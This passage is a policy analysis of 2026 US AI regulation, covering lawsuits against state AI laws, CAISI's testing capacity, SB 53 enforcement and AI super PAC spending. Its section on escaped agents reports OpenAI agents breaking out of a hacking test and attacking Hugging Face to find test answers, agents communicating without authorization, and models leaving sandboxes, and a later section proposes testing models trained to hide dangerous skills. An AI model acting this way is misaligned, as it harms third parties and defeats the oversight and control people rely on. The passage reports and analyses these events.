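The Justice Department's known court filings against state AI laws support cases that xAI started. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's argument that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems forced developers to discriminate, because they could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account. The argument would apply well beyond AI, because federal employment law has restricted unintentional discrimination since the 1970s. Colorado repealed its law before any court decided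 the point. The replacement is due to take effect in January 2027 and could be challenged in a new suit.

In Minnesota, the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it argue for xAI without joining the case. Neither suit concerns the frontier laws.

States can also sue AI companies without an AI statute. On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under laws against deceptive business practices. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The First Amendment will be less of an obstacle to these suits, since it does not protect misleading advertising.

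| Case | Subject | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's training-data law | Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* | California's climate disclosure laws | Ninth Circuit blocked parts on 9 November 2026 |
| xAI's Colorado suit | Discrimination by AI systems | State repealed the law in May 2026 |
| xAI's Minnesota suit | Ban on "nudification" software | Justice Department backed xAI in August 2026 |
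| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Safety claims about ChatGPT | States filed on 14 October 2026 |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California's laws on election deepfakes | Trial judge struck down two laws in August 2025 |
| Protect Democracy's records suit | The White House's secret review framework | Government withheld 30 records on 30 October 2026 |

### The rulings that would change most

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 could come at any time. If the judges uphold Bernal's ruling on narrow grounds, little will change. If they apply strict scrutiny even to required disclosures of facts about training data, a developer could ask a California judge to suspend SB 53 within weeks, and would have a good chance of blocking the duty to publish risk assessments.

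A ruling on the June export directive, or on the next one like it, would decide how much power the White House already has. If Commerce may withdraw a model by letter, Trump has little reason to accept the FRONTIER Act's hearings and deadlines, but if a court rules that it may not, he would need Congress to grant that power, which he has already used.

The Supreme Court could do more than either by hearing the AB 2013 or climate case and limiting *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. That ruling would bind New York and Illinois at once. It would also bind Congress, which can fix a Commerce Clause problem by passing a law but must itself obey the First Amendment. The FRONTIER Act's requirements to publish frameworks and risk reports would then face the same challenge as California's.

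## Whether the government can judge advanced models competently

If courts let the government review or block AI models, officials will still have to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Supporters of a federal shutdown power assume that officials can do this or soon will be able to. Fathom wants licensed private experts to assess models, largely because it doubts that government can keep up. Free-market groups such as the James Madison Institute fear that officials would decide on political grounds.

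Officials can do harm both by blocking safe models and by approving dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the safe ones. Officials would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. They would also approve one dangerous model, and its users might be less careful with it because it had passed. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, officials would stop only about one safe model.

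### CAISI's money, staff and access

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had about $15 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. IFP counted $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan has run out, which probably explains why ABC News put the budget at $10 million in November. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

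The center has also lost people it could not easily replace. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and then headed AI safety at the center, had also left by late July.

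CAISI has better access to models than its budget suggests. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The agreements also allow classified testing and let experts from other agencies take part, but they are voluntary.

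The June 2026 order gave CAISI a minor role without naming it. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on tests and the voluntary framework, and they need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations.

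The NSA is an obvious choice to judge a model's hacking ability, but CISA is a weaker one. The Brennan Center noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

### What CAISI has tested

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two were not public, which made it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

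CAISI combined the scores with a method from exam statistics. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each problem as a question with difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples its odds of solving a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a problem that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

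CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The models were nearly level on mathematics contests, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent. A government tester should find discrepancies like this. But the eight-month figure is an average across five equally weighted fields, and it would change if CAISI gave hacking more weight.

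In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, also with downloadable weights. CAISI completed its tests 22 days later, which would fit within the 30-day review period in Trump's order. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

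Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. By another measure, the British institute found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. The two institutes share research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. They later jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

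These evaluations are careful, but they mostly measure how capable a model is. Officials also have to decide how much hacking ability is too much and judge whether a model will do things nobody asked for, as agents did that summer when they escaped from test environments. Nobody has a settled method for either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributes slow preparations partly to "industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk."

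The public also sees only some of the results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

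ABC News overstated the case in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. By December NIST listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, advice on preparing for incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. But the evaluations listed since June cover only Chinese models, so Americans can't read how their government judges the models the White House might delay.

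### The British institute and the developers

Transformer reported in July that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer counted the loan as part of CAISI's funding, and both imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The British institute also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Developers publish "system cards" that describe how they tested a model. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. This is weak evidence, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies kept private. The British institute cannot order a developer to do anything either, but it has more influence within its own government.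 Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

Comparing CAISI with a developer's own safety team is harder, because companies say little about the size of those teams. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, estimated that the number of people working there on the safety of future, more powerful systems had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate is old and excludes people who tested current products, but it suggests that a small government team need not be hopelessly outnumbered.

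The funding gap is much wider. Anthropic's share of its evaluation partnership with Accenture alone is about $200 million a year, 13 times CAISI's 2026 budget. A developer's staff can also test a model throughout its training, and they know how their colleagues built it.

### Saif Khan's complaint

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion of June 2026 on a government that had dismissed the risks. According to PYMNTS, Khan told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts," and that companies now faced an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

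The claim about experts is overstated. CAISI had been testing models for almost two years and had publicly invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs and guest posts. Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

Khan's argument about the approvals is stronger. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took it offline, Transformer reported. But the results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over, and a larger staff at CAISI would not have changed that.

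Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported, and the White House then requested $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027. When ABC News asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from outside advisers. Some people think moving the center's staff closer to the president could bring them more money and attention. The move would also make it easier for the White House to change or suppress a finding it disliked.

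### Proposals to build expertise

In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The bill authorizes $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. House rules had capped the figure at $20 million, according to Transformer.

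IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work in Trump's AI Action Plan and $84 million for all of it. IFP based the estimate partly on talks with evaluation groups, which may tend to think evaluation needs more money, but the larger figure is close to what Britain already spends. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That comparison is less useful because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

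The FRONTIER Act would instead create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, but the bill as introduced in July does little to set up the office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary alone, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill has no special hiring rules for the office and does not mention CAISI, so the new official might have to build a staff while the government's experienced testers stayed at NIST. The Office of AI Security in Trahan's November outline may fix this.

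Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a profitable product. Energy has supercomputers and long experience handling nuclear secrets.

Pay is a problem wherever the office is housed. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington, and a frontier developer may pay a good researcher several times that. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the scale. IFP notes that NIST can already do so for some senior scientists, so the administration could start without Congress. But higher pay may not persuade someone to leave a secure job for CAISI, whose last two directors served four days and three months respectively.

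IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation that could accept money from companies and charities to fund NIST's work, including fellowships. The fellowships would bring in talent quickly, but if AI developers paid for the fellows who tested their models, this would create the same conflict of interest as letting developers pay their auditors.

Outside testers could reduce the number of experts the government needs. IFP thinks industry already measures general ability well, so CAISI could focus on questions that require secret information, such as whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Officials would still need enough skill to tell a good tester from a bad one, especially if they license verifiers.

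### Could a new office write its rules in 180 days?

The record of comparable offices suggests that the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for rules on safety frameworks and verifiers is too short.

| Office | Starting point | Milestone | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Announcement, November 2023 | First testing agreements, August 2024 | 10 months |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Law, July 2002 | Ready to operate, April 2003 | 9 months |
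| CHIPS Program Office, at NIST | Law, August 2022 | Final rule limiting how subsidized chipmakers expand in China, September 2023 | 13 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Law, July 2010 | Main mortgage rules, January 2013 | 30 months |
| New York's AI office | Amended law, March 2026 | First full-time hire, September 2026 | 6 months |

The accounting board is the closest match because it registers and inspects auditors. Congress gave it reliable funding and 270 days to get ready, and it needed almost all of that time. The CHIPS office had billions of dollars to distribute and special hiring powers, but it still took more than a year to finish that rule.

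Ordinary procedure alone would take most of the 180 days. Agencies commonly allow 60 days for public comment, and the White House can take up to 90 to review a major rule. That would leave 30 days to find an under secretary, hire a staff and write the draft. NIST is allowing more than eleven weeks for comments on its current draft about harmful uses of AI, even though the document will not be binding.

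Congress could let the office issue temporary rules first and take comments afterward, or have CAISI's staff start drafting before an under secretary arrives. It could also count the 180 days from when the under secretary takes office. That would make the deadline more realistic, but a president who disliked the law could delay the deadline by appointing no one.

### What would show that capacity is adequate

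Budgets and staff numbers are indirect evidence of competence. A direct test would be to give the center models whose abilities someone else already knows. The NSA and a few developers could prepare 40 models, 20 of them with a dangerous skill, including some trained to hide it during tests. The center would then have to identify the dangerous ones. Even a perfect score would not prove the center reliable, because a center that misses 14 percent of dangerous models still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. The 20 harmless models would give an estimate of the false alarm rate, which matters just as much to developers.

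Congress could also count how often government testers find a serious flaw before anyone else. In June 2026, Amazon apparently reported the flaw in Fable. If outsiders keep finding such flaws first in models that officials have tested, the tests are not good enough to be used to decide what the public may use.

Finally, the center could publish its results on American models six months after each release, by which time developers should have fixed most of the flaws. Readers could then compare the testers' findings with what officials did about them.

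## Whether disclosure and voluntary promises change what companies do

Because the government has so few testers, officials depend heavily on what developers disclose about their models and promise to do about the risks. Some people think publicity is enough to keep these companies careful. Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, journalists and rivals watch them closely, and a company that breaks a safety promise may lose customers and staff. Vice President Vance leaned toward this view at the signing of the September accord.

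Some people expect a company to keep a promise only while doing so requires little sacrifice, and want the government to set limits and punish companies that exceed them. California's SB 53 is a compromise that lets developers write their own promises but allows the state to fine developers that break them. In a report for AEI, Bailey argues that mandated transparency "holds developers to safety commitments."

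### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero in that category.

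Because the researchers used public information, a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study therefore measures openness better than it measures safety. It also can't show that the promises caused the good scores. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, scored at least 60 percent, but they might have taken the same precautions without promising anything to the White House.

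According to the study, the uncertainty comes partly from how the commitments were designed. Their wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. The September 2026 accord has no public monitoring either.

A promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul was easier to check, because companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published one by the end of 2025. Public criticism also sometimes helped bring out late disclosures. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later, after critics complained.

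### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies have been much less willing to stand by promises to stop work on a profitable model, which could cost them billions of dollars, than promises to publish documents, which costs them little.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would continue and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It separated the precautions it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and promised regular public reports on risk.

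Critics answer that competition was foreseeable and that the promise was supposed to withstand it. If a company will pause only when its rivals do, its promise adds little to what an agreement among all of them would achieve. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do no good, but that is a strong argument for a law that binds every developer. The company seems to have accepted this, since in June it proposed giving the federal government power to block releases.

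The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These companies are among the most closely watched in the industry, so their retreat suggests that publicity alone will not hold a developer to an expensive promise.

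SB 53 would not have stopped them, because the state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing one. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises.

### California's first year

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published some kind of safety framework before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California does not require developers to register, so it has no public list of the companies that must comply. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still treated which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be as choices the state had to make. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported.

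The first known complaint came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive test of such independence. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

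Without a public framework, the Midas Project would have had little to compare the release with. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets." But a developer that writes an unclear rule can later choose the reading that suits it, and SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes that reading easier to defend.

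The group complained again in September, saying that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the first complaint, and the state has announced no fine under SB 53. The state has been more active under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September.

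On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over that summer's attack on Hugging Face. He accused the company of deceiving the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, but none under SB 53.

The penalty under the competition law is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit. If a court found 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for one violation. The suit could still hurt OpenAI, because Bonta also wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The case may show that voluntary promises matter more when a prosecutor can treat a broken one as deception.

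Because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups also relied on the competition law when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI business in November.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first yearly summary in 2027, but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The number may be very small. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that when it passed, no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for reporting an incident.

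### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They broke into its systems, apparently to find the answers to the test, and reached five customer datasets. Nobody was physically hurt.

Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The five-day gap is not good evidence of secrecy, because OpenAI took time to connect the attack with its own tests. Nor is the disclosure good evidence of voluntary candor, because OpenAI could hardly have expected its part to stay hidden once Hugging Face had gone to the police.

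OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an internal team noticed unauthorized communication among agents in late May. That detail comes from an investigation that OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to conduct. OpenAI limited the two groups to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, Mission Local reported, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

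| Incident | Who made it public | Did SB 53 require a report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | No, according to a state official |
| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts online | OpenAI, on 20 July | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| Anthropic and Meta models enter other organizations' systems | The companies, after OpenAI's disclosure | No, according to Mission Local |
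| OpenAI agents take over a German website, May 2026 | Reuters, in September | No, according to Mission Local |

Anthropic and Meta may have come forward because OpenAI's case had drawn so much attention, which would support the argument for publicity. The German case supports the opposing argument, since the public learned of it from reporters about four months later.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, and the law does not count deception during a test. California's data breach law generally makes the company whose data was exposed, not the developer of the agents that broke in, responsible for notifying people.

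According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators amended SB 53 to limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He may be right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the last condition wasn't met.

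By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Stricter state rules would also bind its competitors, so the request was not necessarily against its interests.

The best evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from Bonta's complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when its agents got out of control in testing, but told the public about only 27. OpenAI may still have been studying the undisclosed incidents, and some may have been trivial. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes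 after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is a fair warning that companies may be discouraged from disclosing failures. OpenAI published a long account of its failure and was then sued over it. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, which could mean that they had better controls or had kept quiet. Lawyers may now advise companies to disclose only what the law requires.

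### Why the effect is hard to measure

SB 53 largely codifies what big developers already said they did, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out. Their frameworks would therefore look much the same whether or not the law had any effect. Most of these developers have also signed a European code of practice that calls for similar documents, so even a real improvement in 2026 might be due to the code rather than SB 53.

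Research on other industries shows that disclosure can work and that its effects are easy to misjudge. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied Massachusetts water utilities after a federal rule made the larger ones mail customers a yearly report on water quality. In 2008 they compared these utilities with smaller ones that did not have to mail the reports, and estimated that the rule had cut violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 percent. SB 53 has a similar dividing line at $500 million in annual revenue, but too few developers fall on either side for a convincing comparison.

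The evidence that disclosure works is weaker for restaurant grades. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants had to post in their windows to a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that a salmonella outbreak in the region had inflated admissions before the grades were introduced, and that the benefit disappeared when they accounted for the outbreak.

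Counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way, because

incidents disclosed = incidents that happened × share disclosed.

Suppose OpenAI discloses 40 incidents next year, up from 27. It may have had 50 incidents in total and become much more open, or had 120 and stayed about as open as before. Without knowing the total, nobody could tell whether disclosure had improved or safety had worsened.

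### The data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the total number of escapes from testing, whether or not companies disclosed them. Independent auditors could search the same kinds of internal records at every large developer, using one definition of an escape, and compare what they found with what the company had disclosed. They would also need the number of test runs, since a company that tests ten times as much will probably have more escapes even if its controls are better. Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, could supply these figures if the state asked for them.

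Researchers could collect every version of each developer's framework since 2023. Reviewers who did not know the company or the date would then judge whether each change made the promises stricter or weaker, and clearer or vaguer. If promises became vaguer soon after California gained the power to fine companies for breaking them, but only at developers the law covers, that would suggest the law was discouraging firm commitments.

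Neither measure would show whether a company had ever given anything up to keep a promise. To find out, investigators would need internal records of releases that a developer delayed, changed or canceled. The attorney general could subpoena them, as he did for the incidents. A record of managers postponing a profitable launch because the framework required it would be good evidence that the promise mattered, especially if a competitor had just released a similar model.

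California could learn most by widening SB 53's definition of an incident to include harmless escapes, and counting those escapes for a year before the change takes effect. If the escape rate then fell while auditors kept searching just as hard, and fell less at developers the new rule did not cover, the duty to report would probably be part of the reason. If only the number of public reports rose, the rule would have informed people without making the tests safer.

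## Whether industry money decides which laws pass

California's legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in SB 53 before they passed the bill, and they could widen it again. Many people on both sides of the AI debate suspect that donors and lobbyists decide such changes. Each side also tends to think that the level of government it distrusts is easier to capture.

Defenders of state laws say that companies would much rather win once in Congress than fight bills in fifty state legislatures. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws "pointedly supported industry lobbyists." Supporters of a single national standard answer that state legislators have few staff and let outside groups draft bills, so a well-funded campaign can get its own text into law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then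 Trump's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for the wave of state bills and accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy," meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt smaller rivals more than itself.

### Lobbying reports

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but companies give one total for all subjects, and Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and taxes. For the same reason, the filings don't show how much trade associations such as NetChoice spent on AI. The last reports for 2026 are due in January 2027.

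The federal totals leave out advertising aimed at the public, grants to think tanks and state lobbying, which companies report separately to each state. Even so, the AI developers' lobbying spending looks small next to what their executives and investors spent on elections.

### Who paid for the super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million figure in headlines includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending, which was about twice that of the AI super PACs.

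| Group | What it wants | Main known funders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| You Can Push Back | AI regulation | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire |
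| Meta's super PACs | State officials friendly to AI | Meta, which set aside $65 million |

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Even with that condition, the gift can increase the nonprofit's election spending, because money for its other work lets it put more of its remaining donations into campaigns.

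The filings are also incomplete on the other side. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The race against Alex Bores

The clearest attempt to punish a legislator for an AI law came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Fortune (2026) put the total spent supporting Bores at $19 million, which includes spending by other pro-safety groups.

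Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future about two to one, which suggests that money did not decide the race. Leading the Future gained little from his defeat, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue the same agenda.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores to "within a few thousand votes" of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He may be right, but the race was close enough that $8 million of attacks could also have made Bores lose, and there is no way to know how Bores would have done without them.

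There is little sign so far that the attacks have frightened other legislators. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law, the strictest of the three on frontier models, about two weeks after Bores lost. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Wins and losses

AI groups entered few competitive races in November. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table lists some of the main exceptions, mostly from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

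| Race | What AI groups spent | Result in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
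| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
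| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

The losses do not prove that the money was useless. Almost anyone who backed Republicans in close races did badly, because Democrats were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline," but a Republican with no AI money might also have lost South Carolina.

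The industry also did poorly in the primaries, where party matters less. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, Associated Press).

Industry money should sway voters most in primaries, where they cannot simply follow their party. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of about zero on whom people choose in general elections. They found more evidence of an effect in primaries.

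### Why a backed winner proves little

A group can build an excellent record by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that newer industry groups modeled themselves on, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

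A fairer measure would be

extra wins = actual wins − wins expected without the money.

If favorites win 97 percent of the time and candidates in competitive races win half the time, Fairshake's preferred candidates would have won about 81 of the 92 races without its spending. They won 84, and luck could easily account for the three extra wins.

The same caution applies to groups that want regulation. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who support rules on AI and data centers, won all six of its races. If each candidate already had an 80 percent chance of winning, all six would win about a quarter of the time even if the group's money had no effect.

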